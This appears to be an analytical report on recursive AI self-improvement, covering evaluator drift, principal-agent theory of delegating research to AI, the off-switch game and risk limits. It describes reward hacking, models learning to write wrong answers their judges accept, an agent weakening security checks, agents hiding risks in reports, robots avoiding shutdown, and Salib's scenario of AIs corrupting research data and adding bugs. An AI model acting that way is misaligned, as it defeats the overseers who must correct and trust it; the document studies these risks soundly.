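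In the most open setting, the agent had instructions to improve its capabilities without losing existing ones, and to choose the direction itself. In the next, it received a broad goal (reasoning, knowledge or "agentic" work with tools). In the most specific setting, it received a named benchmark and could request its scores. The table gives the final results in per cent.

| What people specified | GPQA Diamond (198 science questions) | AIME 2026 (30 maths problems) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 computer tasks) | SimpleQA (500 factual questions) |
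|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 |
| No direction | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 |
| Reasoning | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 |
| Agentic work | 70.2 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 |
| Knowledge | 53.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 88.0 |
| The benchmark itself (a separate run for each) | not a target | 60.0 | 18.0 | 65.6 |

Terminal-Bench scores rose as people specified more, from 9.0% (8 of 89 tasks) with no direction to 14.6% (13 tasks) with a broad goal and 18.0% (16 tasks) with a named benchmark and feedback. But these are differences of only five and three tasks, and the other benchmarks don't show the same pattern. On SimpleQA, the agent that was given the benchmark as its target finished 16 points below its starting score. On AIME, where one problem is worth 3.3 points, the agent targeting the benchmark did worse than the agents working on tool use and on knowledge. Qu and colleagues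 describe the AIME scores as averages over three attempts, but every AIME score they report equals a whole number of problems out of 30, which would be surprising for averages.

They report only one run for each setting, so nobody can tell how much of this would happen again. That is common in this field. In Chen and colleagues' audit of 90 studies of recursive self-improvement, only 22% checked the results of two or more reruns of the whole process.

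The changes in the knowledge run are harder to dismiss as chance because the tests were larger. SimpleQA accuracy rose from 82.0% to 85.0% after the agent changed its harness, then to 88.0% after it wrote 48 training examples and retrained the model. Meanwhile, its GPQA Diamond score fell from 65.2% to 53.0%, or from 129 correct answers to 105. If we treat the questions as independent samples, each of these changes is about two and a half times its standard error. People had instructed the agent to preserve its other capabilities but gave it no evaluator for that constraint. A new version only had to load and run to be acceptable.

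The unweighted average of this agent's four benchmark scores went from 53.2% to 53.3%. Whether the agent improved depends on how much weight each benchmark deserves, which more training couldn't determine. Someone who wants a reference tool might see a clear improvement, while someone who wants help with science would prefer the original agent.

The agent with no stated direction had this problem too. It chose what to work on, but people wrote the instruction to improve its capabilities and picked the four tests they used afterwards to judge whether it had. Two of its scores rose and two fell.

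Qu and colleagues also let the improver decide when to stop. In some runs, the improver was an outside model rather than the agent itself. GPT-5.6 Sol used only about 1.2 of its thirty hours in the open and broad-goal settings, GPT-6 Astra used between 4 and 7, and the agent improving itself used between 25 and 29. The more capable outside models did not consistently do better, possibly in part because they stopped early.

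### Evaluators that change with the system

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with experiments. It describes a coding agent that edits its own code, producing variants that go into an archive if they perform well enough. Later agents can branch off from any variant in the archive, not just the current best, so the search explores more widely. But the agent cannot change the rules of selection, which determine how the archive works and how the system chooses parents for new variants.

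*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) moves part of the evaluation inside the self-improving system. It divides the search into epochs. During each epoch, one frozen evaluator grades all the agents, for example by reviewing the papers they write. Meanwhile, the search develops other evaluators and tests them against the "anchor", a fixed set of human judgements or other known answers. At the end of the epoch, an evaluator that scores higher on the anchor than the current one replaces it. The system then erases every record that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators are not comparable.

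The anchor limits how far the evaluators can drift. Let Q be an evaluator's true score on the anchor, and suppose that every estimate of Q is within η of the truth. If the candidate with the highest estimate takes over, then

*Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η*

because each of the two estimates can be wrong by at most η. With η at 1 point, a single replacement can lose no more than 2 points. Ten replacements could still lose 20 in the worst case if each candidate competes only with its immediate predecessor. It follows from the same inequality that the total loss can never exceed 2 points if the original evaluator remains among the candidates every time. This is a cheap protection against drift, though it protects only what the anchor measures.

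Changing the evaluators seems to have helped. On DeepSWE, a set of software tasks with their own tests, agents with an evolving code reviewer passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, while a comparable search with a fixed evaluator reached 75.0%.

The evidence is weaker where no benchmark exists. When the system wrote scientific papers, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of them, compared with 21.8% for the fixed-evaluator system. One of the four was the system's own evolved reviewer. Without that reviewer, the rates were about 44% and 26%, so self-grading doesn't explain the gain. But the four reviewers' acceptance rates for the same writer's papers ranged from 5% to 86%, and no human reviewed any of the papers. On mathematical proofs, the system's best prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-designed prover. Excluding the system's own grader removed that advantage,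 with averages of 4.03 and 4.08.

People also changed the criterion during these experiments. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate for human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The search then found a reviewer that was about equally strict with both but somewhat less accurate overall. The researchers, rather than the system, had decided that equal strictness was worth the loss of accuracy.

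Without such an anchor, a model and its judge can go wrong together. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model answer school maths problems, judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and train on its verdicts. Zhou checked the answers against a hidden key that was not used in training. Over two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The model had mostly learned to write wrong answers that the judge would accept.

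Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by stopping the model from reasoning at length before it answered. With normal reasoning, accuracy before training was between 76% and 88%, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only 9 to 13 percentage points. The gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, so a model that is nearly always right can rarely mislead its judge. But people most want to use self-improvement on problems that models can't yet solve. Even then, the failure isn't certain. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a different family of models, the pass rate became inflated in three of five runs.

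Adding more judges didn't fix the problem. After training, a panel of judges from three model families, all of which had to agree, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the most favourable of three runs. Training the model against the panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. Making the judge write down its own answer before using the one it was judging cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1.2% on a set of 128 questions. But even with a good judge, the model hardly became more accurate. The method also needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer it can match exactly, so it offers little help with judging research proposals, let alone goals.

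### The case for an evaluator out of reach

The easiest way for a system to raise its score on a test it can edit is often to make the test easier, so designers keep at least one evaluator outside the system. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, AIDE², which rewrites the code of AI research agents. The researchers gave each agent a public score to guide its work on a task, but used results on private data to decide which rewrites to keep. In an eight-day run, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The score on private data rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that people at the researchers' company had developed over two years.

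They also measured reward hacking on a separate family of tasks. The rate fell from 55% to 32%, although the loop did not select for this. A plausible explanation is that agents that exploit the public score do badly on the private data, so the loop tends to discard them. But these figures come from one run by a company that builds research agents, and 32% is still high.

An evaluator has to be out of reach of the system it evaluates, and it also has to make different mistakes from that system. In Zhou's experiment, the model couldn't edit the judges from other model families, but they still accepted more of its wrong answers after training. The second requirement is one reason the survey by Chen and colleagues ranks evaluators from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, down to a model's own assessment of itself. They observe that self-improvement has worked best where the evaluators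 are strongest.

An outside evaluator also becomes less reliable if a system keeps using the same test to select its changes, because some will pass by luck. In their audit, Chen and colleagues mention an experiment in which up to 20.7% of the changes that existing methods accepted were not real improvements. A method designed for repeated testing reduced that share to zero. Fresh test data would also help, but someone has to produce it.

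The larger drawback is that open-endedness suffers, because a system can only discover what its outside evaluator can recognise. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that an anchor may limit how good their evaluators become, and they add further objectives to get past that limit, but those objectives also come from people. If the human labels in the anchor undervalue an unusual kind of proof, a reviewer that rates it highly will score badly and never replace the current one. A fixed anchor also makes frame lock-in more likely, since the system can't question its goal.

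Removing the anchor wouldn't solve this, because the system would have no way to tell a better goal from an easier one. A more promising approach is to let the system propose changes to the anchor and have people decide whether to adopt them. This is somewhat slower, and people still have to work out whether the system has found a better measure or just a more convenient one.

### Authorised changes and drift

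People sometimes have good reasons to change a system's goal, so a method that blocked every change would be useless. But they need to distinguish authorised changes from unauthorised ones, and they can't do this from the content of a change alone. If λ falls from 10 to 0, the new code is the same whether the company's board chose the new value or the system found that setting λ to 0 raised the score.

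Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, warn that when a system revises its evaluation criteria, a higher score may only mean that it is measuring something else. One way to find out is to score the old and new choices by both the old and the new measure. For the three changes to a training run, this gives:

| Measure | Old choice, B | New choice, C |
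|---|---|---|
| Old, λ = 10 | 20 | 0 |
| New, λ = 0 | 30 | 50 |

The system's log would show a rise from 20 to 50. Of those 30 points, 10 come from scoring B more generously and 20 from replacing B with C, which is a loss of 20 under the old measure. Nobody could see that loss without the old measure. The comparison shows that the supposed improvement depends on the change of measure, but not which measure is right.

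A change to a proxy is easier to check than a change to the goal behind it. When the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces a reviewer, anyone with access to the anchor can test whether the new reviewer agrees better with human judgements. No test inside the system can confirm that people were right to change the anchor itself, but they can check whether someone entitled to make the change approved it before it took effect, and what that person knew. Pu and colleagues require authorisation for any revision of a system's behavioural requirements, and an evaluation of how the revision affects safety and the people concerned.

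A system can also begin to drift without any edit to its stated goal. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent can rewrite both a second agent and its own method of improvement. Some of the benchmark tasks used self-signed security certificates, which software normally rejects, so the first agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later generations inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark. Nobody had authorised a lower standard of security, and the drop did not show in the benchmark scores.

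To catch this kind of drift, people would have to test every generation against the original requirements, including those that don't come up in current tasks. Comparing each version only with its predecessor could miss the drift, because a 1% loss may be too small to detect at any single step. If a later version fails an original test, the record of approvals should show whether anyone intended the change. But the record is weak evidence if the approver had only the system's own description of the change.

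## Delegating research to AI as a principal-agent problem

Someone who approves a change after reading only the AI system's description of it depends on the system as shareholders depend on managers and patients on surgeons. Economists call the party who delegates a task the principal and the party who carries it out, usually knowing more about it, the agent. Anthropic writes that it is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves", which makes the company a principal and its models agents, to the extent that a theory about people applies to software.

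### What the principal cannot see

A principal may lack information that the agent has (hidden information) or be unable to observe what the agent does, even if the result is visible (hidden action). Suppose an AI agent tests change B from the earlier example, which saves 30% of the cost of a training run, and reports a 1% chance of serious failure. The problem is hidden information if the agent's logs support an estimate of 5% and the report leaves this out, and hidden action if the agent ran only two of the ten tests it reports. At an exchange rate of 10, B scores 20 with a 1% risk but −20 with a 5% risk, so a principal who knew the risk was 5% would choose A instead.

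Problems arise when the two parties' aims diverge and at least one of the gaps is present. If both parties wanted the same thing, neither gap would do much harm, because the agent would have no reason to leave out the 5%. A principal who could see everything could correct an agent even if its aims were quite different.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved both. According to an article in the National Law Review, none of the more than 1,200 agents in the test environment alerted a researcher, even though they knew they should not cheat. The developer noticed the attack only after one of the targets had begun to track it.

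Information can also be missing when no model has hidden it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing, in which the company warns that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it uses Claude to speed up its work. Anthropic also says in the filings that it has previously failed to notice an acceleration in its own development until afterwards.

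People outside the company know even less. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR would get employee-like access, to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. But this access mostly helps evaluators learn what employees can find out, and helps much less with anything the agents do that employees miss.

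### Rewards for what can be measured

Rewarding agents for results is an obvious remedy, but it can backfire when a job has several parts and the principal can measure only some of them, as Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991. A school that pays teachers for test scores gives them a reason to spend less time on curiosity and clear thinking, which the tests don't measure.

Suppose an agent has ten hours for two tasks, running experiments and checking them for errors, and the principal can count only the experiments. Without a bonus, the agent spends five hours on each. The principal then pays a bonus of b for every hour spent on experiments. Let m be the number of those hours, and suppose that moving away from an even split costs the agent ½(m − 5)². The agent chooses m to maximise

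*bm − ½(m − 5)²*

which gives m = 5 + b. If experiments are worthless without checks, and checks without experiments, we can write the value to the principal as m(10 − m). Substituting the agent's choice gives 25 − b². The work is worth 25 with no bonus, 16 with a bonus of 3 and nothing with a bonus of 5, although the number of experiments doubles.

In this example the agent's total hours are fixed. If a bonus also made the agent work longer, a small one might be worth paying. Holmström and Milgrom argue more generally that the right strength of a reward depends on what other tasks need the agent's attention, and they describe conditions under which it is best not to reward the measurable task at all.

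Reinforcement learning affects AI agents much as bonuses affect employees, since it makes behavior that scored well more likely. Agents also have limited time and computing power to divide between tasks. The agent in *RSI-Env* that improved on factual questions but got worse on science questions may be an example of the multitask problem.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work so that one agent does the easily measured tasks for strong rewards and another does the rest for weak ones. An AI company can do this cheaply by having a separate model do the checks. Someone still has to test whether the checks work, because a model can learn to fool separate judges too, as in Zhou's experiment.

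### Gaps in the instructions

Even with well-balanced rewards, an agent will meet situations that its instructions don't cover. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, gives economists' reasons why contracts have the same gaps. The parties can't foresee everything, and drafting a term for each case they foresee is expensive. Some terms would be useless because no court could verify whether the parties had kept them. Sometimes a party deliberately leaves a gap because raising the subject would reveal private information. Most of these reasons apply equally to writing an objective for an AI system.

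"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" discusses a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over, because its reward depends only on the boxes. A human worker with the same instructions would walk around the vase, because an employer's order comes with many unstated terms. The worker has learned the customs of workplaces, a court could read a duty of care into the contract if there were a dispute, and a worker who kept breaking things would soon have trouble finding jobs.

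Contracts between people can work even when they are incomplete, because courts, customs and reputations fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need a substitute for these, such as the ability to predict what a human community would approve of and treat that as part of the instruction.

Language models have made some progress towards this since 2018. They have learned from a great deal of text about how people behave, and a current one would probably see the problem with the vase. But people also have a reason to keep unstated terms, because they can lose money or a career by breaking them, while no court can fine a model. AI research also still has few settled customs for a model to learn about, say, how much effort an agent may put into studying the evaluator that will grade it.

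### Formal and real authority

Someone has to make the decisions that instructions don't cover. In 1997 Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal and an agent choose among several projects, some of which would be disastrous. The principal has probability E of learning how good the projects are, and the agent has probability e.

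The principal has the formal authority. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If she isn't, choosing at random would be dangerous, so she accepts the recommendation of an informed agent as long as their interests overlap enough to make this better than doing nothing. If neither of them is informed, no project goes ahead. The agent therefore effectively decides with probability

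*(1 − E)e*

If an agent is informed 90% of the time and the principal's chance of being informed falls from 30% to 5%, the agent's share of decisions rises from 63% to 85.5%. This happens without anyone transferring any rights, so an organisation chart would not show the change.

How much the principal loses this way depends on how likely she and the agent are to favour the same project. Let α be that probability, and suppose that every project except her favourite is worth nothing to her. She can then expect a share E + (1 − E)eα of the best possible result.

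| Principal informed | Agent decides | Principal's result if α = 0.9 | Principal's result if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 63% | 87% | 62% |
| 5% of the time | 85.5% | 82% | 48% |

The principal loses about 5 points when she can no longer follow a well-aligned agent's work, and about 14 when the agent is poorly aligned. This is a decent argument for delegating to a model people have good reason to trust. But the principal needs to know α before she stops checking the work, and it is hard to learn much about α without those checks.

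Aghion and Tirole also found a drawback to close supervision. An employee who expects her boss to overrule her has less reason to investigate, so a boss can sometimes gain by taking on more subordinates than he can follow. There is little sign that AI agents investigate less when they expect to be overruled, so a person who supervises too many of them is overloaded without getting the motivational benefit.

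Anthropic estimates in its automation index that Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic also reports that about 30,000 agents were running on one platform. If a thousand people split the supervision of those agents equally, each would have 30 agents and two minutes an hour for each. The Indian Express reports that employees with access to the company's most capable internal model told METR, in informal polls and interviews, that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that were literally true and they had no more time for review than before, each piece of work would get a twelfth of the attention it used to get.

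The 26% concerns who does the work, so it is not an estimate of (1 − E)e. A model can lead a project that its supervisor understands completely, or only assist on one where the researcher accepts everything it suggests. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so what the principal knows about the agent's share of the work comes partly from the agent.

Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* reports that Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, fears engineers will become "rubber stamps" because they can't check agents' work in time. In Aghion and Tirole's model, rubber-stamping is rational because even a conscientious principal, if uninformed, does better by approving than by refusing everything. People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* quotes a warning in Anthropic's October filing that AI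 could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". In the model, that would lower E, the probability that the principal is informed.

In November 2026 Anthropic said in an amended filing that it would keep people involved in AI development even if full automation became possible. According to the business publication Inc. Russia, the company was considering writing human control into its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules. This could mean requiring human approval for certain research decisions. The National Law Review article similarly suggests that firms require documented approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor.

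An approval rule secures formal authority, but it changes real authority only if it also raises E, for example by giving the approver time, independent tests and the right to ask for more work. The article partly accounts for this by proposing to name a senior person to answer for each highly autonomous system, much as a brokerage must name supervisors for its trading software. That person would need the power to pause the system and enough understanding of it to know when.

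A company could also measure whether its reviewers know what they are approving. A low rejection rate is ambiguous, since the proposals may be good. If the company planted flawed proposals among the real ones, the share that reviewers caught would be some guide to E, but Cao prefers to measure how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is. Either figure would be a better measure of human control than the share of code or research that Claude produces.

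### The off-switch game

An agent with real authority might still hand a decision back to the principal. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues worked out when it would have reason to do so. In their model, a robot's only aim is to do what is good for a particular person, but it doesn't know whether an action it is considering would be good for them. It can act, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

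Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to someone who knows the action's true value, that person allows it when it is worth +10 and prevents it when it is worth −20. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, more than either alternative. In general, if U is the value of the action, deferring to a perfectly informed and rational person is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the better of acting and switching off.

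The robot defers because the person has information it lacks, so its incentive to defer shrinks as it becomes more certain. Let p be the probability that the action is good. The last column of the table gives the error rate at which deferring stops being worthwhile, assuming the person is equally likely to misjudge good and bad actions.

| p | Acting | Deferring to a perfect judge | Gain over the next best option | Break-even error rate |
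|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |

At 99% certainty, a person who makes more than one mistake in fifty is no longer worth consulting. Even a perfect judge is not worth consulting if waiting for the answer reduces the payoff by more than 0.2. The robot also has no incentive to defer to someone who approves everything, because deferring is then worth exactly as much as acting. In the first row, the robot would therefore do better to switch itself off.

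The robot's certainty could also be mistaken. Ryan Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that the incentive to obey a shutdown command can disappear if programmers make an error in the robot's model of what people value. A robot whose faulty model set p at 1 would go ahead, even if a correct model would have set it at 0.6. This argument for the off switch therefore fails when people most need the switch. Carey favoured looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified component.

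Sven Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) makes two further objections. First, although an agent that maximises expected value never expects to lose by receiving free information, one that follows a different decision rule may prefer not to receive it. Second, an agent that wants to learn may doubt that the person's response would reveal their real preferences.

The original game also assumes that the person knows at least as much as the robot, but in delegated research the AI tends to know more. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber and colleagues, 2024), each side has private information. Even when the robot and the person have the same interests and the person is perfectly rational, the best joint strategy sometimes has the robot avoid being switched off. Letting them exchange a limited number of messages can even make the robot defer less.

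A change to the first example helps explain why. Suppose the robot knows whether the action is worth +10 or −20, and the person knows only the odds. Someone who judged by the odds alone would always switch the robot off, for a value of 0. The pair can reach 6 if the robot acts without asking whenever the action is good, or if it asks only when the action is good and the person always agrees, but the person's judgement adds nothing in either case.

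All these results concern an agent that is trying to benefit the principal. A model that has learned to pursue a test score does not have the same reason to defer, no matter how uncertain it is about what people want.

### Models as principals

A model that helps build its successor is an agent of the people above it and a principal to the successor, which may in turn be a principal to the next model. Tirole (1986) studied a simpler chain of an owner, a supervisor and a worker, and showed that the owner has to worry about the supervisor and the worker colluding.

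Suppose people directly supervise only the first model in a chain, and each model reports 90% of the serious problems in the model below it and passes on 90% of the problems reported to it. People then hear about 90% of the problems in the second model and 81% of those in the third. By the eighth model, they hear about fewer than half. This assumes that each model's lapses are independent. If a model inherits a blind spot from the one that trained it, a problem of that kind could pass through the entire chain unreported.

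People can shorten the chain by examining every generation themselves, but this takes time. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that he had recommended 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to limit speed, but it also gives people time to study a model as an agent before it becomes a principal. Two weeks may be too short to find a flaw that only shows up over months of research.

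A model in the middle of the chain would also face a principal's risks. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that these risks would often deter it from building a successor. Salib, a law professor, uses words like "fear" and "want" as metaphors for how a goal-directed system would act. He starts from the usual case for worrying about advanced AI: a capable system can have almost any goal, most goals give it reason to acquire power and resources, and nobody knows how to give it the right one. If these are good reasons for people not to build such a system, they also apply to an AI.

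Salib argues that an AI may not avoid the problem by copying its own objective into its successor. He gives the example of an AI that earns credit for each paper clip it makes. A more capable copy would earn credit for the clips it makes itself, so the two would compete for metal. Even if both earned credit for every clip, whoever made it, they could learn to value different things. The first AI may have learned in training to value bending metal, because that was how it earned its reward, while the successor may discover that casting clips is faster and learn to value that. The successor would then be better at the shared objective but a disaster for the goal the first AI actually learned.

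There is experimental evidence that systems can learn the wrong goal in this way. Salib cites an AI that learned to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to one with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although the spare keys were worth nothing.

Whether an AI would refrain from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognizing the risk, improving itself, and aligning its successor. Salib considers all six possible orders and thinks the one given here is by far the most likely, because most people can follow the argument about risk, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. In that order, a system at roughly human level would stop improving itself until it had solved alignment. He therefore predicts a plateau at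 that level, "at least if the AIs have any say".

Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR attributes much of Anthropic's twofold speed-up to AI. This doesn't refute Salib's argument that AI systems may not want to improve themselves. He expected that people might continue regardless, and he excludes tools with no model of their own goals. But the speed-up makes his argument less reassuring, because the models' own preferences hardly matter if companies can direct them to work on their successors.

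The argument is also weaker if an AI's goal is about the world rather than its own achievements. An AI that wanted there to be more paper clips, whoever made them, would have no reason to object to a better clip-maker if it could give that clip-maker the same goal. Salib expects an AI's goals to be about its own achievements because training rewards it for what it does itself. That is plausible for an AI in a factory, but it is less clear what goal, if any, a language model acquires from predicting text and answering questions.

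Refusing to build a successor may not protect the AI's goal either. If people will replace the AI next year whatever it does, and its goal will then have no influence, a 30% chance of building a successor that shares the goal is better than none. Salib treats the threat of replacement as a reason for an AI to obstruct progress, but it could just as well be a reason to take charge of the next model's training.

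He also considers AIs acting together to stop people from improving AI. They might cooperate well, because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to inspect each other's code. He says they could corrupt research data, add bugs and produce illusory results that lead researchers into dead ends. He thinks this might save people from building something worse. But for a company that has delegated its research, it would be an especially damaging form of hidden action, and the people it was meant to protect would have had no part in the decision.

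### Research in partnership

If the underlying problem is that people know too little about the work, one response is to keep them doing some of it. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), both writing at Meta, propose "co-improvement", in which developers build AI to do research with people instead of aiming to remove them from the process. People and AI would work together to choose problems, design and run benchmarks and experiments, and analyse the errors. They would also develop safety methods, including the values that a model should follow.

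Weston and Foerster suggest treating collaboration as a skill to train. Developers made models good at programming by building benchmarks and training data for it, and they could do the same for research collaboration. Success would mean better research rather than more papers. Weston and Foerster expect collaboration to be faster and easier to steer than autonomous self-improvement, because people and AI are currently good at different things and finding a new paradigm has always taken many failed attempts.

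In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the proposal raises E, because someone who helped design an experiment can judge its result better than someone who reads a summary later. But the proposal comes from a position paper with no experiment comparing the two approaches, so its claim about speed is a forecast. Anthropic's experience gives the forecast some support, since most of the speed-up that METR found came from people using models as assistants.

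That advantage may not last. Daniel O'Connell, co-founder of the AI testing firm EquiStamp, drew a comparison with chess when speaking to Cybernews. At first people were better than computers, then for a short time people and computers together were the strongest, and eventually people had nothing to add. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects. Once it does, keeping people informed would slow the research, and a company would have to do it for the sake of control even though its competitors might not.

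Partnership also involves the AI in choices people might want to make alone. If both sides define the goals together, as the proposal suggests, a model that is better informed and more persuasive than the people it works with could end up with real authority over the goals as well as the experiments. A company could limit this by having people write down their criteria before consulting the model, though it would lose some good suggestions.

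### Where the comparison with employees fails

Employees have their own aims, and employers pay them to serve the employer's. An AI company can use training to shape a model's aims, or at least the behaviour those aims would explain. This gives the company more influence than any employer has, but less knowledge of the result. An employer can safely assume that staff want money, free time and some respect. Nobody has an equally reliable list for a language model, which may not have stable aims at all.

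Much of the economic theory also assumes that the agent can refuse the job, so the principal has to offer terms worth accepting. A model has no outside offer, and no savings, career or liberty to lose if it does the job badly. According to the National Law Review article, a company can delegate work to an AI system, but not responsibility for what the system does. The threat of punishment therefore has to fall on people, and it can deter them only from failures they can foresee or prevent.

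AI agents are in some ways easier to supervise than people. A company can record everything they write, run the same agent a hundred times on one task, and place it in a simulated situation to see what it does, none of which an employer could do to a person. Zinner describes a plan in Anthropic's policy, called "eyes on everything", to record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for threats from people or models. But tests are less useful if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently. And 30,000 agents produce far more records than people can read, so the company has to delegate most of the reading to AI too.

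Large organisations also get some protection from the differences among their staff. In a conspiracy of a thousand employees, somebody is likely to object, get frightened or tell a friend. If each of them independently had only a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that all thousand stayed silent would be about 1 in 23,000. Copies of one model share their training and most of their dispositions, so they are not independent in this way. If one copy sees no reason to tell a researcher, the others may well not see one either.

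## How limits on acceptable risk are set

A supervisor who could see everything an AI agent did would still have to know how much risk to accept, which is the risk limit, r, in the frame. Tests can help show whether a system is within the limit, but not where the limit should be. Engineers, psychologists, economists and regulators have argued about how to set such limits since the 1960s, mostly for power stations, aircraft and chemical plants.

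### Behaviour, opinion and cost

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr suggested inferring the limit on acceptable risk from the risks people already accept. He assumed that society finds a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of a familiar technology by trial and error. For activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity, he compared the death rate per hour of exposure with the estimated benefit in money. For a similar benefit, people seemed to accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they chose than from those they couldn't avoid. The accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so twice the benefit went with about eight times the risk.

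This method treats tolerating a risk as consenting to it, although people may not know about the risk or may be unable to avoid it. Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalysed Starr's data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on his assumptions. The method also needs a long record, which doesn't exist for systems that design their own successors.

Limits can also be set by asking people what risks they would accept. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters about 30 activities and technologies. Participants rated the risk and benefit of each one, and said how many times safer it would have to be, or how many times riskier it could become, to be just acceptable. They considered most current risks too high. This conflicts with Starr's assumption that society has already found an acceptable balance. As Starr had found, they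 would accept more risk for more benefit, but their answers also depended on how much they dreaded a risk and how unfamiliar it was. People would probably dread advanced AI and find it unfamiliar, and so accept less risk from it. However, 76 members of one civic organisation are not a representative sample of the public, and people's answers about a technology they can't yet picture may change a lot with the wording of the questions.

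Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of a precaution with the monetary value of the harm it would prevent. Suppose a new valve would cut the yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of 100 workers at a chemical plant, saving an average of 0.01 lives a year. The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001, so the valve is worth £10,000 a year. Under this method, the plant should fit the valve if it costs less than that and otherwise accept the risk. The method sets no maximum risk, so any remaining risk is acceptable, however large, once every further precaution costs more than it is worth.

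### Fixed limits in older industries

Regulators often prefer a fixed number, though they usually derive it partly from the other methods. American and European rules for large aircraft say that each possible catastrophic failure of the aircraft's systems should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. To set this limit, regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of those accidents came from aircraft systems, so they set a target of one in 10 million hours for all such failures together. They then arbitrarily assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the target equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion hours.

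For nuclear sites, the UK regulator sets a level of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 100 or more people, and aims for 1 in 10 million. HSE published more general guidelines in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001):

| HSE guideline | Level per year |
|---|---|
| Highest tolerable risk of death for a worker | 1 in 1,000 |
| Highest tolerable risk of death for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
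| Risk of death so low that HSE doesn't usually ask for more precautions | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Highest tolerable frequency of an accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 |

As in Starr's method, the figure for accidents with 50 or more deaths came from a study of the risk that society had been willing to tolerate, in this case around the industrial plants on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary.

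A plant whose risk falls between the highest tolerable level and the level that HSE regards as broadly acceptable must still make that risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The phrase goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, in which the court held that an employer could refuse a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed. In the valve example, a cost of £12,000 a year would fail a plain cost-benefit test, but it isn't grossly disproportionate to a benefit of £10,000, so the plant should fit the valve, though it could refuse if the cost were £500,000.

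The 2% limit in the earlier example of changes to a training run did not restrict risks below 2%. ALARP addresses this weakness by applying to smaller risks too. A company that chose a 30% saving with a 1% risk of serious failure over a 29% saving with almost no risk would have to explain why the extra percentage point justified the added risk.

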